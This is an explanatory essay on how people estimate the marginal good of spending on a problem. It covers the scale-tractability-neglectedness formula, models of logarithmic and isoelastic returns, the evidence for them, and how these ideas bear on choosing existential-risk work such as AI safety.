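# How resources and influence reduce existential risk, and how to use that reasoning to choose where to work on AI safety

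## Impact as a function of the resources spent on a problem

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are familiar examples, and much of the more recent worry is about advanced AI. To choose which risk to work on and how, many donors and career advisers now treat the good that people do on a problem as a function of the resources they devote to it, and ask how much good one more dollar, researcher or well-placed person would add.

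Resources here means money, skilled labour, computing power and time, and R is the total spent on a problem. Influence is the ability to change how much other people spend on a problem, or what they do with resources they control. An official who moves $50 million of a ministry's budget into pandemic surveillance has raised R without spending anything of her own. The impact function is a curve showing the good done on a problem at each value of R. To use it, you need to know roughly where a problem is on the curve today and how steep the curve is there.

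### Average, marginal and counterfactual impact

Suppose astronomers have spent $90 million on a survey of dangerous asteroids and have found 900 of them. The survey's average impact, meaning all the good done so far divided by all the resources used so far, is ten asteroids per million dollars. But the remaining asteroids are faint, so the next million dollars will find only two. The survey's marginal impact, meaning the good done by one more unit of resources given what people already spend, is therefore two asteroids per million dollars. A donor who used the average to predict what her million dollars would achieve would overestimate it by a factor of five.

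Suppose she gives the million, but without her a space agency would have put in half of it and found one of the two asteroids. The counterfactual impact of her gift is the difference between what happens if she gives and what would have happened otherwise. That is one asteroid, plus whatever the agency does with the money it keeps. So the same survey yields ten, two or one per million dollars, depending on the question. A donor deciding what to do next should care about the last figure, but most of the method concerns the marginal figure because the reasoning has to start there.

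### Where the method came from

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, began by looking for the best individual charities. In *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (2012), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky reported that its research branch, GiveWell Labs, had spent the past few months mainly on how to choose causes. The branch later became Open Philanthropy and then Coefficient Giving. GiveWell's working hypothesis was that philanthropists think least about which cause to choose, although that choice probably accounts for most of the variation in how much good they do.

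The criteria followed a year later, when Karnofsky (2013), in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, proposed to ask of every cause what the problem is, what anyone could do about it and who else works on it. He wanted causes where philanthropic funding was unusually low relative to "the importance, tractability, and opportunities" around the problem. He judged causes before projects partly because GiveWell's staff had found that they could hardly assess a project without knowing the field around it, including who else might fund it. A first look at a cause took about 20 hours. Karnofsky used no formula and expected the answers to rest on judgement calls.

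The mathematics comes from work on a different question, how to value research on a problem when nobody knows how hard it is. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, addressed this question in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). Researchers will often solve such a problem eventually, so an extra dollar buys a chance of having the solution sooner. Let z be the total invested so far, and suppose that one more dollar adds k/z to the chance of a solution this year, where k is a constant. If having the solution a year earlier is worth B, the dollar is worth kB/z.

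Cotton-Barratt then pointed out that B corresponds to the scale of the problem, 1/z to its neglectedness and k to its tractability. He had not set out to reproduce these informal factors, and he took the match as some evidence that they were robust. This evidence is fairly weak, because one can write any smooth returns curve in this form, as the derivation below shows. The more useful result was a way to quantify tractability, previously the vaguest of the three factors.

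For quick estimates, Cotton-Barratt recommended a variant that uses annual rather than total spending and sets tractability at p/ln(y/z), where p is the probability of success by the time total spending has grown from z to y. He illustrated it with nuclear fusion, putting annual spending at $5 billion, the annual benefit of working fusion at $1,000 billion, and the chance of success at one half by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has today. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so each dollar returns (1,000/5) × (0.5/4.6), or roughly $22. If the even chance came only after a 10,000-fold increase, the logarithm would be 9.2 and the return about $11, so a 100-fold error about the difficulty changes the estimate only by a factor of two. He concluded that tractability may matter less than the other two factors. This holds only where a solution is plausible, because for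 something like a perpetual motion machine p is close to zero, and so is the estimated return.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact, was already using the informal factors. In *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017), it replaced a qualitative score for tractability with a defined quantity, the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve, and acknowledged Cotton-Barratt's work in particular. The organisation still teaches the method. According to its current career guide, *How to make a difference*, an additional person has ten times the impact on a problem that is ten times bigger or ten times more neglected, all else being equal.

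### The three-factor formula

Let S be the scale of a problem, meaning the good done by solving all of it. Let f(R) be the share of the problem that R total resources solve, so f ranges from 0 to 1. The impact function is then S·f(R), and the marginal impact is its slope, S·f′(R).

Hardly anyone can state that slope directly for a problem like nuclear security. The formula therefore splits the effect of an extra dollar into steps. One dollar raises the total by a fraction 1/R, and this fraction is the neglectedness of the problem. It is larger when people spend less. Next, consider a small proportional increase in resources, dR/R. It solves an additional share f′(R)·dR of the problem. Tractability is the share solved per proportional increase, so it is the ratio of these two quantities:

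f′(R)·dR ÷ (dR/R) = R·f′(R)

Multiplying the three factors gives

S × R·f′(R) × 1/R = S·f′(R)

which is the marginal impact again. The units cancel in the same way. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry, on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, sets the factors out as ratios (ITN stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness):

| Factor | Symbol | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Scale (also "importance") | S | good done per share of the problem solved |
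| Tractability (also "solvability") | R·f′(R) | share of the problem solved per proportional increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | 1/R | proportional increase in resources per extra dollar |
| Product | S·f′(R) | good done per extra dollar |

In percentages, tractability is the share of the problem solved per one per cent increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one more dollar represents. The first is then a hundred times smaller and the second a hundred times larger, so their product is unchanged. The entry credits the ratios to Cotton-Barratt. His 2014 text uses kB/z instead, but the two agree, because if an extra dollar adds k/z to the chance of success, then f′(z) = k/z and k = z·f′(z).

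80,000 Hours asks about a doubling of resources because people find that easier to imagine than a one per cent increase. Where returns diminish, however, the first dollars of a doubling do more good than the last. If every doubling does the same amount of good, the average dollar of the next doubling does about 69 per cent as much good as the very next dollar. This percentage is the same for every problem with returns of that kind, so it doesn't change their ranking. The formula breaks down at R = 0, where neglectedness is infinite and tractability is zero, even though the slope itself may have an ordinary finite value. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* avoids this case by assuming that at least $1 million goes to any problem, unless a comprehensive search has shown otherwise.

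### Two problems compared

According to Coefficient Giving, cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives about 100 times as much research funding (over $80 billion a year, against $800 million). If we set the scale of tuberculosis at 1, the scale of cancer is 8. A one per cent increase in research funding costs $8 million for tuberculosis and $800 million for cancer. Purely for illustration, we assume that this increase solves 0.1 per cent of either problem.

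For tuberculosis, $8 million then does 0.001 units of good. For cancer, $800 million does 0.008 units, which is 0.00008 per $8 million. The marginal dollar therefore does 12.5 times as much good in tuberculosis research, even though cancer is a much bigger problem. Dividing the ratio of funding by the ratio of scale gives the same answer, 100/8 = 12.5. Someone who favours cancer research would have to believe that a given proportional increase in funding solves at least 12.5 times as large a share of cancer as of tuberculosis.

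The comparison's main weakness is that the death and funding figures do not cover quite the same problem. Treatment programmes prevent deaths from both diseases, but the funding figures leave them out. 80,000 Hours warns against this kind of mismatch because it distorts the ratio of scale to spending, on which the answer depends. It also notes that a narrow problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one. Malaria, for example, will look more pressing than global health as a whole because it is one of the most promising parts of global health.

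It is also hard to decide what counts as spending on a problem. 80,000 Hours counts only the money and staff that people deliberately direct at it. For instance, very little money goes directly to preventing the causes of ageing, but a great deal of biomedical research contributes to this by accident. 80,000 Hours accounts for such indirect work under tractability, because doubling the deliberate effort solves less of a problem when others have already tried the promising approaches for their own reasons.

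For an existential risk, the natural unit of scale is a reduction in the probability of catastrophe. Suppose 100 people work full time on a problem, and solving it completely would lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. If doubling the number of people would solve 1% of the problem, the extra 100 people would together lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001 percentage points each. 80,000 Hours reaches the same figure with a points system in which every two points stand for a factor of ten, so users can add scores instead of multiplying. Its staff call such absolute figures extremely approximate and prefer to use the scores only to compare problems.

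### Whether splitting the estimate helps

The main complaint about the derivation is that its terms cancel for every smooth curve, so the identity holds whether returns diminish, rise or stay flat. The essay *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* calls this bare version "assumption-free" and therefore uninformative about the prospects for future work. To conclude that neglected problems are good places to spend money, we also need a claim about what real returns look like.

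John Halstead, one of the critics listed in the EA Forum entry, argued in 2019 that the formal version is redundant. He was then at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. To state a problem's tractability, you must know what share of it, say, ten per cent more money would solve. Stating its neglectedness requires knowing how many dollars that ten per cent is. If you know both, you already know the share solved per dollar, so you don't need a separate term for neglectedness. Halstead would instead define tractability as the share solved per extra dollar and treat existing spending as one influence on it among others, such as political opposition or how much coordination a solution needs.

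Halstead's examples are estimates that don't use the factors. One is Jason Matheny's calculation that a $20 billion system to detect and deflect asteroids would do as much good as saving a life for every $2.50 spent. If that figure is right, a donor can compare it with the cost of saving a life through a health charity without finding out what the world already spends on asteroids.

Michael Dickens had made a different objection in 2016, that people fund interventions while the three factors describe whole causes. A score for a whole field leaves out what a donor most needs to know, which is how good the individual projects are, since a crowded field can contain an excellent overlooked project and a neglected field can contain nothing worth funding. To choose where to give his own money, Dickens compared promising organisations directly. He looked at what each had achieved, how good the evidence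 was and how the effect of the next dollar might differ from that of earlier ones.

Multiplying the three factors also compounds their errors. If each factor is typically off by a factor of three and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of nearly seven. The errors may not be independent when people score the factors by feel. A neglected problem often stays large because nobody works on it, and it looks easy to make progress on because options that need few resources remain. An informal scorer can therefore count the same neglect in all three factors. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the informal version risks double counting and offers the formal definitions partly to address this.

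The parts are often easier to estimate than the whole. For technical AI safety research, it is very hard to say what an additional $1,000 would achieve, or even to tell whether someone else's answer is sensible. It is easier to find out roughly how much money the field receives, to argue about how good a solution would be, and to ask researchers what they would expect from having twice as many colleagues. Each of these estimates draws on different evidence, so making them separately can expose mistakes that a single overall guess would hide. The identity guarantees that the three estimates together leave nothing out.

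80,000 Hours defends the framework on similar grounds. Its staff think it sensible to compare interventions directly when there are data on their cost-effectiveness in terms of a common outcome. They use the three factors for political advocacy, original research and fields with no well-studied interventions, which describes most work on existential risk. Even then, they want two problems to differ by four points, a factor of 100, before they feel reasonably confident about which is better to work on.

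The critics do not really deny this. Halstead accepts that the factors help when a direct estimate is out of reach, and Dickens would use them for a rough overview before looking at particular projects. The remaining dispute is over how often a direct estimate is good enough. An error of a factor of seven is large for bed nets, where trials exist. For a risk that nobody has studied closely, a direct guess could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, in which case the three-part estimate is probably better.

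This defence assumes that people can judge tractability without knowing the slope of the curve. Under logarithmic returns, where every doubling of resources does the same amount of good, R·f′(R) is the same at every level of spending, so a judgement made when a field spends $10 million a year still applies when it spends $100 million. On other curves, tractability changes as spending grows, and an estimate from a field's early years could be badly out of date.

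## Why returns usually diminish, and how fast

For most problems, nobody can observe the shape of the impact function, because it depends on what would happen at levels of spending the world has never reached. So people derive it from assumptions about how hard the problems are, and check the result against fields with a long history, such as drug development.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

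Cotton-Barratt models a problem as having a fixed difficulty D. Total spending of D solves it completely, and any smaller amount achieves nothing. In hindsight, a graph of success against spending is therefore a single step. Beforehand, nobody knows D, so we can only plot the probability that total spending of R is enough to solve the problem, which rises gradually as R grows.

Cotton-Barratt is considering problems that need to be solved only once and that resemble no large class of earlier problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but it consists of one known task repeated many times, so a planner can estimate the cost fairly well. For fusion, we may not even know the cost to within an order of magnitude. He suggests that a problem is this uncertain if no tenfold range, from X to 10X, has more than a 30 per cent chance of containing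 its difficulty, D. If the probability distribution for D is this spread out and also reasonably smooth, it is fairly flat over its central range on a logarithmic scale. He therefore treats it as exactly flat between a lowest plausible difficulty a and a highest plausible difficulty b.

On that scale the distance from a to b is ln(b/a), and spending R covers a distance of ln(R/a). The chance that R is enough is the share of the distance covered:

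f(R) = ln(R/a) ÷ ln(b/a)

The slope of this curve gives the chance that one more dollar solves the problem:

f′(R) = 1 ÷ (R × ln(b/a))

The marginal chance of success is therefore proportional to 1/R. Tractability, R·f′(R), is 1/ln(b/a) at every level of spending, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount, ln 2/ln(b/a), to the chance of success.

Suppose a is $1 million and b is $10 billion. The ratio of b to a is 10,000, and its natural logarithm is about 9.2. The chance of success is 25 per cent if total spending is $10 million, 50 per cent at $100 million and 75 per cent at $1 billion. Each doubling of spending adds about 7.5 percentage points, whether from $10 million to $20 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. An extra $1 million adds about 1 percentage point when the total is $10 million, but only about 0.1 when it is $100 million.

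These are the chances as they look before anyone starts work. If people have already spent R, and would have noticed a solution, then D must be larger than R. We can delete the part of the range below R and scale up what remains, whose length is ln(b/R). The next doubling covers ln 2 of it, so the chance that the next doubling succeeds, given failure so far, is

ln 2 ÷ ln(b/R)

as long as 2R is no larger than b. In the same example:

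| Spent so far without success | Chance that the next doubling succeeds | Chance that the next $1 million succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | 1.4% |
| $100 million | 15% | 0.22% |
| $1 billion | 30% | 0.043% |

The chance that the next doubling succeeds rises with each failure because the model treats $10 billion as certain to be enough, so each failure leaves the same total probability spread over a shorter range. Once $5 billion has failed, the model gives the next doubling a 100 per cent chance. The chance per extra dollar also falls more slowly than 1/R. It falls by a factor of 6.7 rather than ten between the first two rows, and starts to rise past about $3.7 billion. The model is a poor guide near its upper limit, because hardly anyone who had seen $5 billion spent without a result would be so confident about the next doubling.

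One remedy is to make success by b probable rather than certain, as Cotton-Barratt did in his fusion estimate. Another is to drop the upper limit. Cotton-Barratt points out that someone who knew nothing about the scale of a problem, and had seen R spent without success, would hold beliefs that follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of needing more than a given amount falls as a power of that amount. The next dollar then has a chance of α/R of bringing success, where α is a constant that describes how quickly large difficulties become unlikely. The chance that doubling total spending brings success is 1 − 2^(−α), however much has already been spent without success. If α is 0.15, that chance is about 10 per cent. But someone with these beliefs is certain that the problem has a solution, which is too optimistic for some problems, and α is harder to judge than a plausible upper limit.

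All these versions contain the factor 1/R, which is the main reason for trusting that factor. It is wrong when we know something definite about how many resources a project requires. If a project includes a routine part that requires 1,000 units, it can't succeed with fewer, and returns increase before they diminish. If a slow but reliable method requires 100,000 units, much of the probability is concentrated at that figure, and a total just short of it is worth less than the formula implies.

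### A field of many problems

Most money goes to fields with many problems, where it makes sense to ask about actual as well as expected benefits. Cotton-Barratt argues that returns are roughly logarithmic here too. He assumes that the problems' difficulties range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable, and that no single solution is worth far more than the next best. If one solution is worth far more, the field's curve has one large step, and the model for a single problem may fit better.

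Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each, ten that cost about $10 million and ten that cost about $100 million. If researchers always take the easiest remaining problem, they spend $10 million on the first group, $100 million on the second and $1 billion on the third. Each group does about the same amount of good, since a problem's value does not depend on its difficulty. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore buys about the same benefit, as under logarithmic returns.

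Researchers who knew each problem's value and difficulty would do better to start with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, which Cotton-Barratt calls optimal selection. When costs vary over more orders of magnitude than benefits do, the ranking depends mostly on cost, so the argument about groups still holds, though perhaps over a different range of spending. At the other extreme, researchers who knew neither value nor difficulty would work in parallel, dividing their money equally among all the unsolved problems. Real fields are somewhere in between, so he expects their results to fall between those of the two strategies.

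He tried the parallel case in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes 1 unit to solve, and each of the others takes 5 per cent more than the one before. The hardest needs about 125 units and all of them together about 2,610 (his total of 2,484 leaves out the last problem). Working in parallel, researchers solve 16 problems with the first 200 units, 58 with 1,000 and 81 with 2,000. We can compare this with solving the easiest problems first, which is also the optimal order when all benefits are equal. Researchers then solve 49, 80 and 94 problems with the same amounts. The table shows how much the marginal return falls between 200, 1,000 and 2,000 units.

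| | From 200 to 1,000 units | From 1,000 to 2,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic law | to 1/5 | to 1/2 |
| Easiest first | to about 1/4.5 | to about 1/2 |
| All in parallel | to about 1/4 | to about 1/1.4 |

Knowing which problems are easy greatly increases what researchers achieve with the first 200 units, but has less effect on how quickly their returns diminish. The gap in the last column arises near the end of the list, when only 19 problems remain and each receives a larger share of the money, which partly offsets the rise in difficulty. With 200 problems instead of 100, returns fall by a factor of 1.9 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, close to the factor of 2 expected from logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt suspects that the gap is an artefact, because in most real fields more work raises new questions and the list gets longer.

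The problems in the spreadsheet are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale by construction. The spreadsheet can therefore show that the order of work has fairly little effect on the shape of the curve, but evidence that real problems are spaced this way has to come from data.

### How good the evidence is

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, proposed logarithmic returns as a general law for fields with many disparate problems. He meant a law like Moore's law, a good first approximation over a reasonable range. He also noted that if a field's resources grow exponentially and its returns are logarithmic, its output should grow linearly, because the logarithm of an exponential is linear. This prediction is easier to check than the law itself.

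The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reasoned in the opposite direction in *Scientific Progress* (1978), inferring a logarithmic law from his observation that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources of science grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt found Rescher's work only after his own model had produced the same prediction, so Rescher's observation is somewhat better evidence for the model than a curve fitted after the fact. The observation still depends on how one decides which discoveries are first-rate.

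Drug development seems to fit as well. The United States has approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate while research spending has grown exponentially. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Since approvals per year held roughly steady, annual spending must have risen about a hundredfold. If returns had followed the square root of total spending, approvals per year would have risen about tenfold as spending grew steadily by a hundredfold. The drug data would therefore favour the logarithm quite strongly if nothing else had changed.

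But other things also changed. Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview with one of the researchers who documented the decline, lists causes including approval rules that tighten and rarely loosen, a habit of responding to problems by adding money and staff, and too much faith in molecular biology and the mass screening of compounds. Tighter rules would have raised the cost of a drug even if the industry had never expanded. Because spending rose over time, the totals cannot separate the effect of using up the easy discoveries from the effect of other changes over the same period. Cotton-Barratt himself says it is unclear how much of the decline comes from used-up opportunities. The trend also turned slightly upwards after about 2010, while the number of eligible patients per new drug fell, so a count of approvals is an unreliable measure of the good done.

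Experience curves are more indirect evidence. For many products, each doubling of production cuts the unit cost by a fixed percentage. Cotton-Barratt derives this from the logarithmic law by assuming that firms put effort into learning in proportion to their production, and that the effects of breakthroughs on cost multiply, so if two breakthroughs would each halve the cost, both together cut it to a quarter. Each doubling of production then brings the same number of breakthroughs, and so the same percentage saving. He suggests that Moore's law for computer chips has the same origin.

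The cost reductions multiply. If each doubling of resources cuts the cost of a product by 20 per cent, then after ten doublings a dollar buys about nine times as much of it, and each doubling has added more to that amount than the one before. Returns are logarithmic when measured in breakthroughs but much better when measured in goods per dollar. Anyone applying the logarithmic law to an existential risk therefore has to specify whether papers, solved problems or the probability of catastrophe is logarithmic in resources, because the law cannot hold for all of them if they are not proportional to each other.

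Cotton-Barratt also mentions the well-known, roughly logarithmic relation between people's consumption and their quality of life. His model can explain this pattern if people buy the cheapest large improvements first, such as clean water before a mansion. We can infer little about research from it, though.

Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding is the hardest to reconcile with the law. He compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in young ones. On a square-root curve, a tenfold rise in resources lowers the marginal return to 32 per cent of its former value, compared with 10 per cent on a logarithmic curve. Cotton-Barratt thinks this fits his model, which he expects to understate returns early in a field's life and overstate them near its end. He doubts, however, that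 the number of good contributors is a good measure of progress. That doubt is reasonable, but several fields that deal with existential risk are young, and the one piece of evidence about young fields suggests that their returns diminish more slowly than people usually assume.

For an established field, the law lets us estimate from past progress what more money would do. In Cotton-Barratt's example, if the resources for medical research grow by 3 per cent a year, and the research adds six months to healthy life expectancy each decade, then each 3 per cent increase adds 0.6 months. A doubling takes about 23 such increases, so it adds roughly 14 months. This estimate requires a measurable outcome, a long enough record of it, and knowledge of how much of the progress to credit to the research rather than to, say, better diets or less smoking.

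The evidence makes it likely that returns diminish in large, mature fields. A logarithm is a sensible first guess for how fast, but the evidence does not show the exact shape of the curve.

### Curves that are flatter than logarithmic

Economists call returns isoelastic when the marginal value of spending R is proportional to R^(−η) for some constant η. A one per cent rise in spending lowers marginal value by about η per cent, whatever the level of spending. Returns diminish more slowly when η is smaller. They are logarithmic when η = 1 and follow a square root when η = 0.5.

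There is a reason to expect such curves that doesn't go through the difficulty of problems. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, an essay on the EA Forum, begins instead with everything a funder could spend money on. Rank these opportunities by cost-effectiveness x, the good done per dollar. Let E(x) be the money that the funder could spend at a cost-effectiveness of x or better, as a share of all the money that the opportunities could absorb. If the money follows a Pareto distribution, then

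E(x) = (m/x)^α

where m is the cost-effectiveness of the worst opportunity and a larger α means that very good opportunities are rarer. A funder who starts with the best and works downwards has spent E by the time the next dollar does x units of good. Solving for x gives

x = m × E^(−1/α)

This is an isoelastic curve with η = 1/α. With α = 1, a funder who accepts half the cost-effectiveness finds twice as much to fund. With α = 2, she finds four times as much, so her spending can quadruple before the value of her marginal dollar halves.

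The logarithmic law is the case α = 1. If all problems are equally valuable, a problem that costs twice as much is half as cost-effective. If their difficulties are also evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, doubling the maximum difficulty of the problems solved roughly doubles the total cost. In a comment under the essay, Cotton-Barratt still found his own model more natural for research breakthroughs, but thought a Pareto distribution might suit opportunities to fund research. A funder who advertises that she will pay for mediocre research will probably receive many proposals for it.

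The derivation fails at the very start of the curve. A Pareto distribution has no upper limit on how good an opportunity can be, so when η is 1 or more, the formula implies that the first dollars spent on an untouched cause do infinite good. The formula is therefore useful only above some existing level of spending. The derivation also assumes that the funder can tell good opportunities from bad ones. If she ranks them by expected cost-effectiveness, the curve describes the good she expects to do, and systematic errors in her ranking would make the true curve different.

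Whether cost-effectiveness follows a Pareto distribution is partly an empirical question. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* tests this on global health estimates from the Disease Control Priorities project. It concludes that cost-effectiveness does follow one, but says more data are needed on the most cost-effective interventions, where a log-normal distribution could still fit better. If it did, η would change as spending grows, because a log-normal distribution thins out faster at the top. The derivation also depends on how much money each intervention could absorb, which a list of cost-effectiveness estimates doesn't include.

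### What η is for GiveWell, and for research

The best-known figure for how fast returns diminish comes from global health. *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework* (Favaloro and Berger, 2021) describes how Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) set the minimum cost-effectiveness for its grants. Open Philanthropy modelled returns to the opportunities GiveWell finds as isoelastic with η = 0.375, which corresponds to an α of about 2.7. Expected funding for GiveWell's recommendations had roughly doubled since 2019, and the model implied that this would cut marginal cost-effectiveness by 23 per cent, since 2^(−0.375) is about 0.77. Logarithmic returns would have implied a fall of 50 per cent.

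Over larger changes in spending the curves separate further:

| η | Marginal value after a doubling | Marginal value after a tenfold rise | Growth in spending that halves marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 (GiveWell's opportunities) | 77% | 42% | 6.3-fold |
| 0.5 (square root) | 71% | 32% | 4-fold |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 50% | 10% | 2-fold |

GiveWell estimates that its top charities prevent a death for around $5,000 (Berger and Oehlsen, 2023, *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations for the Next Few Years*). If that were the marginal cost today, a tenfold rise in spending would raise it to about $11,900 with η = 0.375, and to $50,000 with logarithmic returns. A funder who paid for the whole expansion would care about the average dollar in it, which would do 57 per cent as much good as the first dollar with η = 0.375, and 26 per cent as much with logarithmic returns.

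The low value for GiveWell is consistent with the logarithmic default, because how fast returns diminish depends on what the money buys. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* quotes a later post in which Open Philanthropy wrote that it tends to think of returns to grantmaking "as logarithmic by default", and Open Philanthropy had already said in 2021 that it expected research and advocacy to be closer to logarithmic than GiveWell's charities. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, illustrated the difference with two imaginary charities that each receive $10 million and then another $10 million. A bednet charity might achieve 1,100 units of good per dollar with the first $10 million and 1,000 with the second, because it can move on to a region with only slightly less malaria. A charity that researches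 malaria treatments might fall from 2,000 to 500, because there may not be enough suitable scientists to hire.

These figures are invented for illustration. Returns in the research example diminish because money arrives faster than trained people, whereas in Cotton-Barratt's model they diminish because researchers use up the easier problems, however slowly they work. Part of the effect in the example might therefore disappear if the charity had ten years to grow. A simple isoelastic model doesn't distinguish between these causes. Berger and Favaloro acknowledge that theirs assumes the same trade-off between scale and cost-effectiveness no matter how quickly spending rises.

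Returns also diminish more slowly for a funder who can choose among more options. Suppose two equally needy regions have logarithmic returns, and other funders spend $10 million in one and $20 million in the other. A donor with $30 million should put the first $10 million into the region with less funding and split the rest equally. This brings both regions to $30 million and cuts her marginal return to a third of its initial value. If she could work only in the region with less funding, her $30 million would bring it to $40 million and cut her marginal return to a quarter. GiveWell can choose among many countries and several diseases, so its overall returns could diminish much more slowly than those of any one programme in any one place. A funder who supports only one narrow kind of research has fewer alternatives as returns fall.

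An individual funder's returns also diminish more slowly when others fund the same work. In 2023 GiveWell's median projection was that it would raise $421 million in 2024 from sources other than Open Philanthropy, which was committing about $100 million a year. If Open Philanthropy had doubled its contribution, the total would have grown by only 19 per cent, and with η = 0.375 the marginal value would have fallen by about 6 per cent. Berger and Oehlsen give this as a separate reason why the returns to their support for GiveWell diminish slowly. In fields such as farm animal welfare, where Open Philanthropy provides a much larger share of the money, doubling its grants would increase the total by a much larger percentage. So η has to be applied to everyone's combined spending, and a funder who applies it only to her own budget will usually overestimate how quickly her returns diminish.

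The value of η also determines how quickly an estimate of tractability goes out of date. Under isoelastic returns, tractability is proportional to R^(1−η), so it stays constant as spending changes only when η is 1. When η is 0.375, a tenfold increase in spending raises tractability about 4.2-fold. Someone who updated neglectedness but not tractability would conclude that the marginal dollar had lost 90 per cent of its value, when it had lost 58 per cent.

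Most work on existential risk is research and advocacy, so Open Philanthropy's reasoning would put η near 1. But the foundation describes its view of research and advocacy as a prior, and it cited Cotton-Barratt's model for its logarithmic default, so its opinion adds little independent evidence to his. For a young field, Wagner-Döbler's result would suggest something closer to 0.5. It seems sensible to start from 1 and check whether the conclusion still holds at 0.5. If a field has grown tenfold since someone last estimated its marginal returns, the two values give current estimates that differ by a factor of about three, and if it has grown a hundredfold, they differ by a factor of ten.

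## When a neglected problem is a good bet and when it is not

Even if logarithmic returns keep each problem's tractability constant as spending grows, tractability could still differ enormously between problems. A donor could then infer little from a problem's small budget about how much good her money would do. The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that such large differences are rare.

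### The hundredfold range

Kwa's baseline problem has a 10 per cent chance of being solved if its resources double. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable, but people rarely find such a problem that is also large and neglected. If a problem were ten times less tractable than the baseline, each doubling would add only 1 percentage point, so reaching a 10 per cent chance would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times today's resources. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than this. With 1,000 times the resources, he would expect much better odds than 10 per cent of starting a Mars colony or settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open question in mathematics.

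Most problems would therefore be within a factor of 100 of each other in tractability. 80,000 Hours scores problems over a range of eight orders of magnitude for scale, six for neglectedness and four for tractability. If tractability varies by only two or three orders of magnitude, as Kwa believes, scale and neglectedness will usually determine which problem scores higher.

Kwa cites the philosopher Toby Ord's rough estimate of a 0.1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the next century, and the roughly 30 per cent that many alignment researchers give for advanced AI. On these figures, if the two fields were equally neglected, work on AI would be three times as valuable as work on nuclear war even if nuclear war were a hundred times more tractable.

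The top of Kwa's range follows almost directly from arithmetic, since no doubling can solve more than the whole problem. The bottom is a judgement, which we can check against the model of unknown difficulty. For a doubling to add only 1 percentage point in that model, the highest plausible difficulty would have to be 2^100 times the lowest, or about 30 orders of magnitude, and hardly anyone is that uncertain about what a solution costs. Tractability is more likely to be very low because we doubt that any amount of money would work. If the difficulty could plausibly vary by a factor of 1,000, but there is only a 10 per cent chance that a solution exists in that range, each doubling adds about 1 percentage point.

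Kwa makes exceptions for problems that may have no solution even in theory and for those that nobody knows how to attack. He quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming as saying that Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because it had no way to attack them. The second exception could matter a great deal for AI. A comment under the essay cites Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, as saying that the institute saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem. If the institute was right, the hundredfold range doesn't cover that problem.

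He also excludes problems whose returns are far from logarithmic. For example, if your garden is full of rubbish, each load costs about the same to remove, however much you have already spent.

In the comments, Kwa discusses a school pupil who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without solving it. He puts her chance of solving it in the next 100 hours above 1 per cent, even if the problem looks really hard. A critic replies that her failure so far is evidence against her succeeding, and that an estimate below 1 per cent is reasonable if she has tried everything she knows and can't learn anything new. Kwa concedes that this is true of some problems, but thinks a whole research field is more like a pupil who can keep learning. His range is therefore most convincing for fields that are still finding new methods.

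### Whether other people have already looked

A problem's neglect is no reason to choose it if all other funders share your values, know at least as much as you do and always give where the next dollar does the most good. Suppose two problems look equally large and equally tractable to you, and one receives $100 million a year and the other $10 million. The formula makes your dollar ten times as valuable in the less-funded field. But these funders would have moved money between the fields until a dollar did equally well in both, so the gap in funding would mean that the better-funded field is ten times better in some way you can't see. A problem with no funding at all would be a worse choice than either, since these funders would have ignored it only if its first dollar did less good than their last dollar elsewhere.

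Real funders are somewhere between this extreme and choosing at random. Suppose the larger field's budget is r times the smaller's, and a share s of that gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, reflects things other funders know and you don't. A dollar in the smaller field then does r^(1−s) times as much good as one in the larger field. If r is 10, the smaller field's advantage is tenfold when s is 0, about threefold when s is one half, and gone when s is 1.

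There is some reason to think s is small when people choose between causes. *Against neglectedness*, an essay that criticises 80,000 Hours for relying on neglectedness, looks at a Wikipedia list of 76 UK-based animal charities and finds four that seem to focus on factory farming. In the comments, its author argues that if people choose rationally within a field, they should also choose rationally between fields, so it would be a good sign if many people already worked on a cause. Another commenter answers that people think about the two choices very differently and are more rational when choosing within a field. This seems right for existential risks, because many of the people who would benefit are not yet born and cannot vote or donate.

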